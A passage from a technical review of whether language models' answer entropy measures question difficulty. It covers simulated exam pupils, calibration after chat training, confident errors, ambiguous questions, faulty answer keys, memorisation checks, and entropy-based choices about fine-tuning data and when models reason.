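| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker mathematics simulate pupils better. The Gemma models had the highest correlations, but accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than either Qwen model and still had a lower correlation than both. Combining the three best Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because the models were chosen based on their results on the same questions. A plain average of all ten models gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74, still far above anything on the medical exams. Asking the models directly what percentage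 of pupils would succeed gave correlations close to zero.

It is unclear how much the role-play contributes. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on the USMLE, for example, went from 94.6% to 93.9%. Their prompts deliberately included little detail about what a weak student is like. Acquaye and colleagues used the assessment's own descriptions of each level, and their simulated pupils did get better from level to level. But sampling 300 answers per question from an imperfect model would produce a range of success rates even without role-play. A comparison with the model's ordinary answer probabilities would show whether the simulated class adds anything, and it would take one run per question instead of 300.

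Simulated pupils were also poor at reproducing real pupils' mistakes. Their most common wrong answer matched that of real pupils on 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Chance would give 33% with three wrong options and 25% with four.

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reviews earlier simulations and notes that each model generally needed its own prompt. *SMART* (2025) controls ability more directly than prompting does, by training a simulator to answer like a student at a given point on the ability scale. It draws abilities from the range found among real students, scores the simulated answers and refits the difficulty scale. The method needs real student answers to start with, so it suits an exam board adding questions to an existing exam.

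An exam board needs difficulty values, which even a good ranking doesn't provide. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested ten models on questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. The models' estimates ranked the questions usefully but were systematically off in level and spread. Entropy doesn't naturally map onto the Rasch scale either, so a board would have to convert it using questions of known difficulty. The board could also use those questions to choose the model. With 300 of them, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.06, which is small enough to tell Llama 3.1 70B from Mistral 7B but not to separate the better models.

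### Why entropy can fall as difficulty rises

In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks predicting students' performance were more certain about harder questions. They trained three small networks on mathematics answers from Eedi, an online learning platform, to predict from a student's past answers whether that student would get the next question right, a task called knowledge tracing. The average entropy of the predictions had a strong negative correlation with question difficulty (Pearson's r = −0.62), whereas a measure of difficulty should correlate positively.

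This entropy measures uncertainty about whether the student will pass or fail, not about which option is right. It is highest when the chance of success is 50% and falls on both sides:

| Predicted chance of success | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.199 |
| 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.199 |

As questions get harder, entropy rises if the chance of success drops from 95% to 50%, but falls over most of the range if it drops from 60% to 10%. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which questions and students are in the data. Mitton and colleagues explain that their networks could confidently predict failure on hard questions but were only moderately confident of success on easier ones. They add that a perfectly calibrated network wouldn't show such a drastic reversal.

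The entropy was still higher when the networks' predictions were wrong, as intended. But it can't rank questions by difficulty, because a question that nearly everyone passes has the same entropy as one that nearly everyone fails. The same problem would arise if someone asked a language model whether a typical student will answer correctly and took the entropy of "yes" and "no". The probability of "no" is a better measure of difficulty there.

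## Confident errors, ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys

Even a correctly computed answer entropy can mislead, because it measures how widely a model spreads probability across the answers, not whether its answer is correct. A model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer, or split it between two correct ones. The answer key may be wrong, or the question and its answer may have appeared in the training data. Each of these problems needs a different check.

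### Confident errors

Pretraining teaches a model to match its training text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a question asks whether the colour of a bullfighter's cape or its movement provokes the bull, and 19 out of 20 passages say the colour. A model that matches those passages gives the colour a probability of 0.95 and the movement 0.05. The entropy of this distribution is only 0.199 nats, which marks the question as easy, but the model's answer is wrong because it is the movement that provokes the bull.

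TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, but the top probability predicted errors on them almost as well as on MMLU. The AUCs were 0.67 and 0.69 respectively, averaged over the models that Plaut and colleagues tested. Training text often contains corrections alongside a popular falsehood, which may be why many models were less sure of their wrong answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, however, average token entropy was close to chance on TruthfulQA.

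A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it has repeatedly answered correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters each open trivia question six times, and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. When they asked the known questions again with different instructions, the models got 4% to 14% wrong. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

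To check that the models still had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal vectors in a direction associated with right answers. On one of the two question sets, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of their errors on known facts. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes similar cases in which semantic entropy, the entropy of many sampled answers grouped by meaning, was also low, so drawing more answers wouldn't have exposed these errors.

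Rewording the question is a weak check for confident errors, because when a model could otherwise answer correctly, its confident errors recurred across prompts more consistently than its other errors did. Comparing its answer with a second model's is more useful. When Simhi and colleagues compared two models' errors on questions both could otherwise answer correctly, the overlap was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 means identical sets. A second model helps less with popular falsehoods, because different developers train on much of the same text.

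Detecting confident errors requires an outside source. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper, argues that most current methods measure the consistency of a model's outputs and can't detect a stable wrong answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy signal reversed on questions about citations, and recommends looking up the citations.

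### What chat training does to the probabilities

After pretraining, developers train chat models to give answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as right. This changes which probabilities are optimal. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. In pretraining, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.6. Now suppose that training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model chooses A with probability q, its average reward is

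0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, although A is wrong in 40% of cases.

Developers usually limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the standard penalty, the optimal new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(expected reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.92. It no longer matches how often A is right, but it still carries some information, because an even split between two options would have stayed at 0.5.

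The 14 chat models that Plaut and colleagues found overconfident in 2024 had all gone through this kind of further training. Across these models, accuracy correlated at −0.21 with calibration error, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models, and at 0.83 with the AUC of the top probability. The table shows results for eight of the models, averaged over five question sets and two prompts.

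| Model | Accuracy | AUC of top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.71 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.86 |

Lucky guesses account for part of the correlation. With four options and blind guessing, the highest possible AUC is about 0.59 at Falcon's accuracy and 0.95 at Llama 3 70B's. Lucky guesses don't explain why SOLAR and Mixtral did worse than the less accurate Llama 3 8B. Differences in chat training are a possible cause.

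Lucky guesses may also explain why Plaut and colleagues found the lowest average AUC, 0.58, on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They suspected that its deliberately tricky wording was to blame. But WinoGrande questions have only two options, so a blind guess is right half the time. Applying the earlier correction for lucky guesses to the average figures gives an AUC of about 0.75 for WinoGrande and 0.76 for MMLU. This rough calculation suggests that the wording explains little of the difference between the two datasets.

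Newer evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-trained versions. For pairs of trivia questions, it measured how often the model gave the correct answer a lower probability on the question with higher semantic entropy. Instruction training lowered this figure from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B, but raised it from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction training can therefore damage the ranking of questions as well as the calibration, but it doesn't always.

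Most of the evidence on models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length concerns their confidence after a chain of thought, so it doesn't show how the training affected their direct answers.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair with some labelled questions. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted a two-parameter curve to the confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on MMLU. This cut the calibration error on new questions from 0.18 to 0.09. The correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't repair a bad ranking.

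### Sharpening can change the ranking

Sharpening can change which of two questions has the higher entropy, even if the order of the answer probabilities within each question stays the same. The simplest way to sharpen a distribution is to lower the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. The table applies this to two distributions from the earlier comparison of entropy, top probability and margin.

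| Option probabilities at temperature 1 | Entropy | Option probabilities at temperature 0.5 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.940 | 0.942, 0.019, 0.019, 0.019 | 0.284 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.673 | 0.692, 0.308, 0, 0 | 0.617 |

At temperature 1, the first question has the higher entropy and counts as harder, but at 0.5 the second does. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This nearly eliminates the first question's three weak alternatives but leaves the second question's single strong alternative with nearly a third of the probability.

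The sharpened entropies rank the two questions correctly if the model was calibrated at temperature 1, because it is then more likely to be wrong on the second. Changing the temperature can also reverse the order of top probabilities. An even split between two options has a top probability of 0.5 at any temperature, but the top probability of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 rises from 0.4 at temperature 1 to 0.571 at 0.5. Either measure is guaranteed to give the same order at every temperature only if every question has two options.

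Two models with the same knowledge but different chat training may therefore produce different difficulty rankings. Researchers should compute all scores at the same temperature, normally 1, and report it. With a few hundred marked answers, they can also recompute the entropies at several temperatures and compare the AUCs without rerunning the model.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

High entropy can result from a question having several right answers rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge. Tomov and colleagues give the example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", which has three right answers. They counted how often Wikipedia links each one to the fire triangle, and found shares of 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. A model that matched these shares would have an entropy of 1.1 nats despite knowing all three answers. If a test offered all three alongside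 nitrogen but counted only oxygen as right, the question would look hard and the model would usually be marked wrong.

Tomov and colleagues split a model's expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = ambiguity + ignorance

Ambiguity is the entropy of the true distribution of answers. Ignorance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from that distribution. The same even split can come from either:

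| Case | True distribution | Model's probabilities | Ambiguity | Ignorance | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two right answers | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One right answer | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

No formula applied to the model's probabilities alone can separate the two cases. For any set of probabilities, the true distribution might match them exactly, which would make ignorance zero, or the only right answer might be the model's least likely option. With n options, that option has a probability of at most 1/n, so ignorance would be at least ln n. Replacing entropy with the margin or the top probability doesn't help, because both are functions of the same probabilities.

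When a question has exactly one right answer, ignorance is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy guarantees some ignorance, because no option can then have a probability close to 1. Low entropy implies low ignorance unless the model is confidently wrong, which can't happen very often if its average loss is low.

In tests on six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking questions by the model's ignorance when the questions were trivia with single answers. It scored 0.57 to 0.67 on a set of ambiguous questions and 0.52 to 0.59 on a set with several right answers. These results depend on treating Wikipedia counts as the true distribution of answers, so a model that put all its probability on one correct answer, such as "heat", would count as partly ignorant.

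*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) avoided that assumption by accepting any valid answer and predicting ordinary errors. Uncertainty still predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Entropy also detected ambiguity poorly. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUC of 0.54 on one large set and 0.56 on another. Depending on the model, a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.69 to 0.73 on the first set and about 0.62 on the second.

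Even a weak ambiguity detector helped predict errors. One question was how many levels Pac-Man has, which could be 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The predictor estimated a 73.8% chance of error from semantic entropy alone, but nearly zero when the estimated ambiguity was added. For Qwen3-14B, adding ambiguity raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.42 to 0.51 on one question set and from 0.64 to 0.76 on the other. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

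The kind of ambiguity also matters. *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty methods lost much less accuracy on vaguely worded questions than on questions with several right answers, because most of the vague ones still call for a single answer. A multiple-choice question with two defensible options is closer to a question with several right answers.

A researcher can find such questions by looking for probability concentrated on two or three options in every option order, then asking the model about each option separately. If the model accepts two of them as correct, a person should read the question. The spread of probability over the options a model rejects is not a reliable clue. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, measured this spread for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found almost no correlation between models on individual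 questions.

### Faulty answer keys

If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer with low entropy is marked wrong, so its answer looks like a confident error. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates, from an expert review of a sample, that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, the worst subject examined, 57% of questions had a fault. The key was wrong for 33% of all virology questions, 14% were unclear and 4% had several right answers.

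These faults matter for answer entropy because much of MMLU-Pro comes from MMLU. Goncharov and colleagues write that MMLU-Pro's single correct option "eliminates ambiguity in evaluation", but that is true only if the key is right and no other option is defensible. The filter that removed easy questions may have raised the share of faulty ones, since models tend to fail a question whose key is wrong. If 6.5% of the 13,937 original questions were faulty and all of those survived the filter, they would make up 11% of the 8,051 that remained. The later expert review should have removed some. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared writing errors in the two benchmarks and found that the revision also introduced new faults.

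Some faults affect a whole group of questions in the same way. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys that treat depreciation or percentage growth at a constant rate as linear, when the process is exponential. A model that calculates correctly would be marked wrong on all of these questions. Several confident errors on similar questions are therefore a reason to check the key first.

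Hao and colleagues looked for faulty answer keys by running two models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and flagging questions on which both confidently gave an answer different from the key's. The more confident the models were, the more often the flag was correct. On MMLU, however, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the key was wrong, and it could make the same mistake as the other two models. The evidence from images is stronger because people checked the results. About two thirds of the images that this method flagged and a standard method missed had wrong labels.

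Song and Park replaced the wrong options with names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious. Average accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.2% to 98.6%. They then reviewed 30 questions from four benchmarks that models still failed. Of these failures, 21 were side effects of the method. For example, if a question asks which item is *not* a mammal, every city is a right answer. Only nine pointed to possible faults in the benchmark, including three wrong answer keys.

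The method also misses most faulty questions. In 373 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed, it flagged two of the nine faulty ones and none of the sound ones. A likely reason for the misses is that a wrong key often names something relevant to the question, so it can still be the best of the three options left once the correct one is removed.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled 100 school mathematics questions that the MMLU experts had also reviewed. The labels differed on one question, where an expert had replaced a correct key with a wrong one. A reviewer should verify a suspect key against a textbook or a worked solution, preferably before seeing the model's answer.

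### Memorised and guessable questions

Public benchmarks circulate on the web, so their questions can end up in training data together with the answers. A model that has memorised the correct answer gives it with low entropy, however hard the question is. If the model has memorised a wrong answer from the key, that answer is scored as correct, and neither entropy nor accuracy shows the error.

One check is to hide the question and show only the options. Song and Park did this with 1,000 four-option questions from each of four benchmarks, so random guessing would score 25%. The figures are averages across their three models.

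| Benchmark | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% |

These results don't prove memorisation, because a model could work out the answer from the options alone. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the best ending to a passage, and a badly written ending may look wrong even without the passage.

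An option's familiarity can also be a clue to the right answer. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) estimated how prominent each option was in Wikipedia without using the question. Always choosing the most prominent option was correct for 34.0% of a set of four-option science questions and 30.9% of a set of four-option biopsychology questions. A model that favours familiar terms could therefore appear to know some answers that it doesn't. The familiarity of the right answer had little or no relation to how many students chose it, so any drop in entropy it causes is weak evidence of how hard a question is for people.

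Adding wrong options written by a model may help or hurt. The same strategy scored 38.5% on the biopsychology questions with options from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 25.9%, close to chance, with options from GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, but results from other models don't establish the size or direction of the effect there.

The hidden-question test also works with entropy. If entropy is low without the question, the model is relying on the options or on memory. If it is high without the question and low with it, the question's text matters, but the model may still have memorised that text. One test for memorisation is to change a fact in the question so that a different option becomes correct. A model that keeps its old answer with the same confidence probably isn't using the changed fact. Unpublished questions avoid this problem.

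### An audit of 200 questions

Sorting questions by entropy and correctness shows which of these problems to look for. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and a researcher has already ruled out format mismatches and order bias. With a cut-off of 0.5 nats, the invented results are:

| | Marked right (140) | Marked wrong (60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Low entropy (120)** | **102:** known answers, memorised questions, answers the options give away | **18:** confident errors, faulty keys |
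| **High entropy (80)** | **38:** lucky guesses, hesitant but correct answers, ambiguous questions | **42:** missing knowledge, questions that need written reasoning, ambiguous questions |

The 18 low-entropy answers marked wrong should be reviewed first, because there are few of them and they mix two problems that need different remedies. A faulty key has to be corrected, while a confident error means that entropy has failed to measure the question's difficulty. Suppose ten of the 200 keys are wrong, and the model confidently gives the correct answer to six of those questions. All six would be in this group, so checking the 18 would uncover six faulty keys, while checking 18 questions at random would uncover about one.

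A second model from another developer can help order the questions within the cell. If it confidently chooses the same option as the first model, the answer key is the most likely source of the error, although both models may share a misconception. If it chooses the key's answer, the first model is probably wrong. Asking the first model again several times, with a plain prompt and a few solved examples, can then show whether it can answer correctly.

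The next questions to check are the high-entropy ones on which two options have similar probabilities, whether the answer was marked right or wrong, because these are the most likely to be ambiguous. The 102 low-entropy right answers can wait, but a sample of them should go through the hidden-question test, especially if the questions are public.

Correcting answer keys also changes the measured AUC. The table gives 8,400 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the score only distinguishes low from high entropy, 4,284 of these pairs are in the correct order and 3,432 are tied, for an AUC of 0.71. Moving the six wrongly marked answers to the "right" column raises the AUC to 0.76.

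The higher figure is too favourable if the researcher has checked only that cell. Every correction there turns an apparent failure of entropy into a success, while faulty keys elsewhere go unnoticed, including any that match a wrong answer from the model. To get an unbiased AUC, the researcher should check a random sample from all four cells and report the result separately from that of the targeted search.

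## Using the score to sort training data and decide when to reason

An imperfect difficulty score may be good enough for preparing training data or deciding whether a model should reason. A developer who misjudges a question's difficulty in either task usually loses only some computation or a little accuracy, whereas an exam board that misjudges it may grade people unfairly. Both tasks involve chains of thought, which take a lot of computation because they often run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, while a direct answer can be a single token.

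### The fine-tuning pipeline

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on examples from one field. The cheapest kind of example is a question with its correct answer. A more expensive kind adds a chain of thought from a larger model, which the smaller model learns to imitate. This is called distillation. Goncharov and colleagues used answer entropy to decide which questions should get the expensive kind:

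1. The small model to be trained, the student, answers every question with one token, and the researcher records the full-vocabulary entropy.
2. The researcher sorts the questions by entropy into easy, medium and hard groups.
3. The student trains on the easy and medium questions, with only the correct answer as its target.
4. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, writes a chain of thought and an answer for each hard question.
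5. The student trains on those responses.

The student models were Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-4-mini. Goncharov and colleagues used 70% of MMLU-Pro for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. In the shorter of their two experiments, steps 3 and 5 each lasted five epochs (passes through the training data).

The boundaries between the groups are uncertain because the text divides the questions into equal thirds, but the pseudocode uses quarters. Goncharov and colleagues also discarded easy and medium questions to match the size of the smaller hard group, which is difficult to reconcile with equal thirds. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the boundaries in the published code.

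They balanced the test questions in the same way. They grouped the questions by each student's own entropies, so the two students probably had different test sets. The accuracies below can therefore be used to compare training methods, but not to compare the students with each other or with ordinary MMLU-Pro scores.

| Questions trained with reasoning | Qwen 3B, 10 epochs | Phi-4-mini, 10 epochs | Qwen 3B, 20 epochs | Phi-4-mini, 20 epochs |
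|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 39% | 51% |
| All | 49% | 62% | 50% | 63% |
| Easy and medium | 47% | 58% | – | – |
| Hard (the pipeline) | 50% | 60% | 52% | 64% |

The paper gives conflicting values for two of the ten-epoch figures. Phi-4-mini's accuracy without reasoning is 46% in the text but 55% in a table, and the higher value would shrink the pipeline's advantage from 14 points to 5. Qwen's pipeline result appears as both 50% and 51%.

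We can learn little about entropy from the large gap between the first and last rows. A student trained only on correct answers learns to answer immediately, while one whose training ends with chains of thought presumably reasons first. Reasoning alone can greatly raise accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so part of the gap would probably appear however the researcher chose the hard questions.

A fairer comparison is with full distillation, where the student learns from reasoning on every question. After 20 epochs, the pipeline was ahead by two points for Qwen and one for Phi-4-mini. These leads could be due to chance, because the test set had at most 2,400 questions, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about one point. The pipeline's clearer advantage is that it matched full distillation with 81% less data.

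That saving comes from restricting reasoning to the hard questions and from training on reasoning for only half of the epochs. In the ten-epoch experiment, Qwen's pipeline used 801,000 training tokens, 59% fewer than the 1,957,000 used by full distillation. For Phi-4-mini the reduction was 64%. These totals seem to count each example once, because the totals for the pipeline and a reversed version, which uses reasoning for the easy and medium questions instead, add up to almost exactly the total for full distillation plus plain training. The 59% and 64% reductions therefore come from restricting reasoning to the hard questions. Counting every pass adds the effect of the shorter schedule and raises the saving to about 80% for Qwen and 82% for Phi-4-mini.

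### What the controls show about entropy

The closest test of the entropy sort reverses it, giving reasoning to the easy and medium questions and plain answers to the hard ones. Qwen scored three points lower with the reversed version than with the pipeline, and Phi-4-mini scored two points lower, although the reversed version used more reasoning data. Both versions end with training on reasoning, so the students' final answer format shouldn't explain the difference. The gaps are small enough that chance could account for much of them, but they were in the same direction for both students.

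Goncharov and colleagues didn't report a random split, so it is hard to tell whether entropy selected especially useful questions or whether a modest amount of reasoning on any questions would have been enough. Comparing the pipeline with its reversed version doesn't resolve this, because the two differ in both the difficulty and the number of the questions with reasoning. A better control would give reasoning to a random set of questions as large as the hard group and keep everything else the same.

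Another possible explanation is that the students benefited from longer reasoning examples rather than from harder questions. If the three groups were equal in size, the token totals imply that DeepSeek's responses to Qwen's hard questions were about 38% longer than those to the others, and that its responses to Phi-4-mini's hard questions were 12% longer. Student entropy therefore seems to contain some information about how much a larger model writes.

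The case for training on easy and medium questions with plain answers is also stronger for Phi-4-mini than for Qwen. When Goncharov and colleagues trained on each group separately with plain answers, Phi-4-mini did better with the easy and medium groups than with the hard group for the first ten epochs, but they found no significant difference for Qwen. Curriculum learning, with questions sorted from easy to hard and plain answers throughout, gave results that depended heavily on the schedule. With a longer schedule, Qwen levelled off at a lower accuracy and Phi-4-mini soon began to overfit.

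They also sorted the questions by cross-entropy, the loss −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives the correct answer. This score requires the answer key but, unlike entropy, it detects confident mistakes. Even so, the two scores gave comparable results for Qwen, and entropy did better for Phi-4-mini. Goncharov and colleagues suggest that entropy benefits from using the whole distribution instead of one option's probability.

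Entropy can be computed without an answer key, but this matters less here than usual because plain training on the easy and medium questions requires the key anyway. For the hard questions, a key could also be used to remove DeepSeek responses with wrong answers. Goncharov and colleagues describe training on DeepSeek's whole response and mention no such step.

### Numerical answers on GSM8K

Goncharov and colleagues also applied the pipeline to MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The method suits MedMCQA because each answer can be a single label. GSM8K has no options, and its numerical answers may take several tokens. The paper's scoring prompts all ask for an option number, and the paper doesn't define a single-token score for numerical answers.

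The entropy of the number's first token would be a poor substitute, just as it can mislead when a model splits the label "10" into two tokens. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, an even split between 140 and 149 gives a first-digit entropy of zero, while an even split between 99 and 101 gives 0.693 nats. A score for the whole number would have to combine the probabilities of all its tokens or use the final answers from several samples. Until the scoring method for GSM8K is clear, the GSM8K results aren't evidence for single-token answer entropy.

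### Reasoning only when confidence is low

A similar idea can save computation after training. The model first answers directly, then reasons only if its confidence in that answer is below a threshold. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this approach, called confidence-gated chain of thought, on three open models with adjustable reasoning, using about 10,000 questions from seven benchmarks.

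They compared four measures of confidence, none of which is answer entropy:

- **Margin:** the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens.
- **Perplexity:** a measure of how improbable the model found the tokens of its own direct answer. For a one-token answer with probability p, it equals 1/p, so it ranks questions exactly as the top probability does.
- **P(True):** the probability of "True" when the model considers in a second pass whether its answer is true or false.
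- **Stated confidence:** a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes after its answer.

The margin and, for one-token answers, perplexity are closely related to answer entropy because all three come from the same distribution. For each model, the table shows the measure that reduced the use of reasoning most, with a threshold meant to keep accuracy within one point of always reasoning. The last column shows the accuracy the model would have if it reasoned on the same share of questions, chosen at random. This estimate is calculated from the model's accuracies with and without reasoning.

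| Model | Measure | Always reasoning | Gated | Share of questions with reasoning | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 79.9% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 83.8% | 82.8% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 79.1% | 78.4% | 90.8% | 77.1% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, gating by the margin was clearly better than chance. The model skipped reasoning on 32% of questions but saved only 13% of the extra tokens, an average of 65 of the 483 that reasoning normally adds per question. This is probably because it would have reasoned only briefly on the questions it was confident about. Qwen3-32B skipped reasoning on 26% of questions and saved 19% of the extra tokens.

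Using the margin did not reduce reasoning for either Qwen model, because the procedure chose thresholds that sent every question to reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's margins and perplexities mostly fell in a narrow range, which made it hard to separate right answers from wrong ones. Answer entropy might have the same problem, because it is close to zero when the margin is close to 1.

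With a perfect gate, which triggers reasoning only when the direct answer is wrong, GPT-OSS-20B would have reasoned on 45.9% of questions and scored 85.0%. This is 5.1 points higher than always reasoning, so on about 5% of questions the direct answer was right and the reasoned one was wrong. The actual gates mostly erred by triggering reasoning when it wasn't needed. With thresholds chosen for the highest accuracy, Qwen3-8B reasoned unnecessarily on 50.8% of questions and failed to reason when it would have helped on only 1.2%.

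The benefit also depended on the task. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B could match their full accuracy with 30% to 50% fewer tokens on general knowledge, common-sense questions and story-based puzzles. On GSM8K, there were few tokens to save because direct answers were usually wrong. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, a perfect gate would have saved more, but the confidence measures were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

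### A router based on the first 64 tokens

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used entropy to decide when a model should reason, but they measured it at the start of a response instead of at an answer token. Their router, described in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, lets the model begin an ordinary response, records the entropy of each of the first 64 tokens, and then chooses among a direct answer, an ordinary response and an explicit chain of thought.

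The router's choice depends mainly on how the entropy changes. It selects a chain of thought if entropy falls steadily, and a direct answer if entropy rises clearly, or rises even slightly while the total is high. This is almost the reverse of confidence gating, where high entropy triggers reasoning. Xia and colleagues observed that reasoning helped most on tasks where early entropy fell, and argue that reasoning is unlikely to reach a reliable conclusion when uncertainty stays very high.

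They tested the router on 15 benchmarks and seven models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, and report token savings of 16% to 55% at comparable accuracy. Their highest accuracies aren't achievable in practice, because the researchers had the model produce a direct answer as well as the routed one and used the answer key to pick the right one whenever the two differed. The table gives the results of routing alone, with a separate decision for each question.

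| Model | Always chain of thought | Routed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 58.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 65.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 71.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.8% | 76.8% | 38.1% |

A simpler version decided once per benchmark whether to use reasoning, based on 50 sample questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was more accurate than routing each question separately (59.9% against 58.9%) and used fewer tokens per question (113 against 177). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recognising which benchmarks need reasoning, rather than which questions within them do.

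Chain of thought raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K from 8.4% to 74.1%, but lowered it on GPQA from 33.9% to 24.8%. A developer could detect a difference as large as GSM8K's without measuring entropy, by comparing accuracy with and without chain of thought on a few dozen labelled questions of each type. It makes sense to run that comparison first and to consider scoring individual questions only where the two accuracies are reasonably close.

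### Stopping a chain of thought early

A model can also start reasoning on every question and stop once the entropy of its answer is low. *EntroCut*, a method by Yan, Liu and Wang (2026), checks this whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks the start of another round of reflection. It temporarily ends the reasoning, adds "So the final answer is" and averages the entropy of the next few tokens. If the average is below a threshold, the model stops reasoning and writes its response. This measure is similar to single-token answer entropy, but it uses several tokens, and the mathematical answers have no option labels.

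Yan and colleagues tested two small DeepSeek reasoning models on four sets of competition problems and other mathematics questions. *EntroCut* used 19% to 48% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by 0.2 to 4.2 points. Their results on AIME 2025 include two useful controls. Each cell gives the accuracy and average token count.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
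| Full reasoning | 25.4% / 15,099 | 42.3% / 14,319 |
| Stop when entropy is low | 23.8% / 7,913 | 38.1% / 9,555 |
| Stop at a fixed length | 21.9% / 8,547 | 37.0% / 9,537 |
| Stop when entropy is low and answer at once | 22.0% / 7,591 | 17.2% / 6,816 |

For the larger model, stopping at a fixed length used almost the same number of tokens as the entropy check and was only 1.1 points less accurate. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and each model attempted them 16 times, so the gap is about five of 480 attempts. Most of the saving therefore came from shorter reasoning in general, and the entropy check added little for this model.

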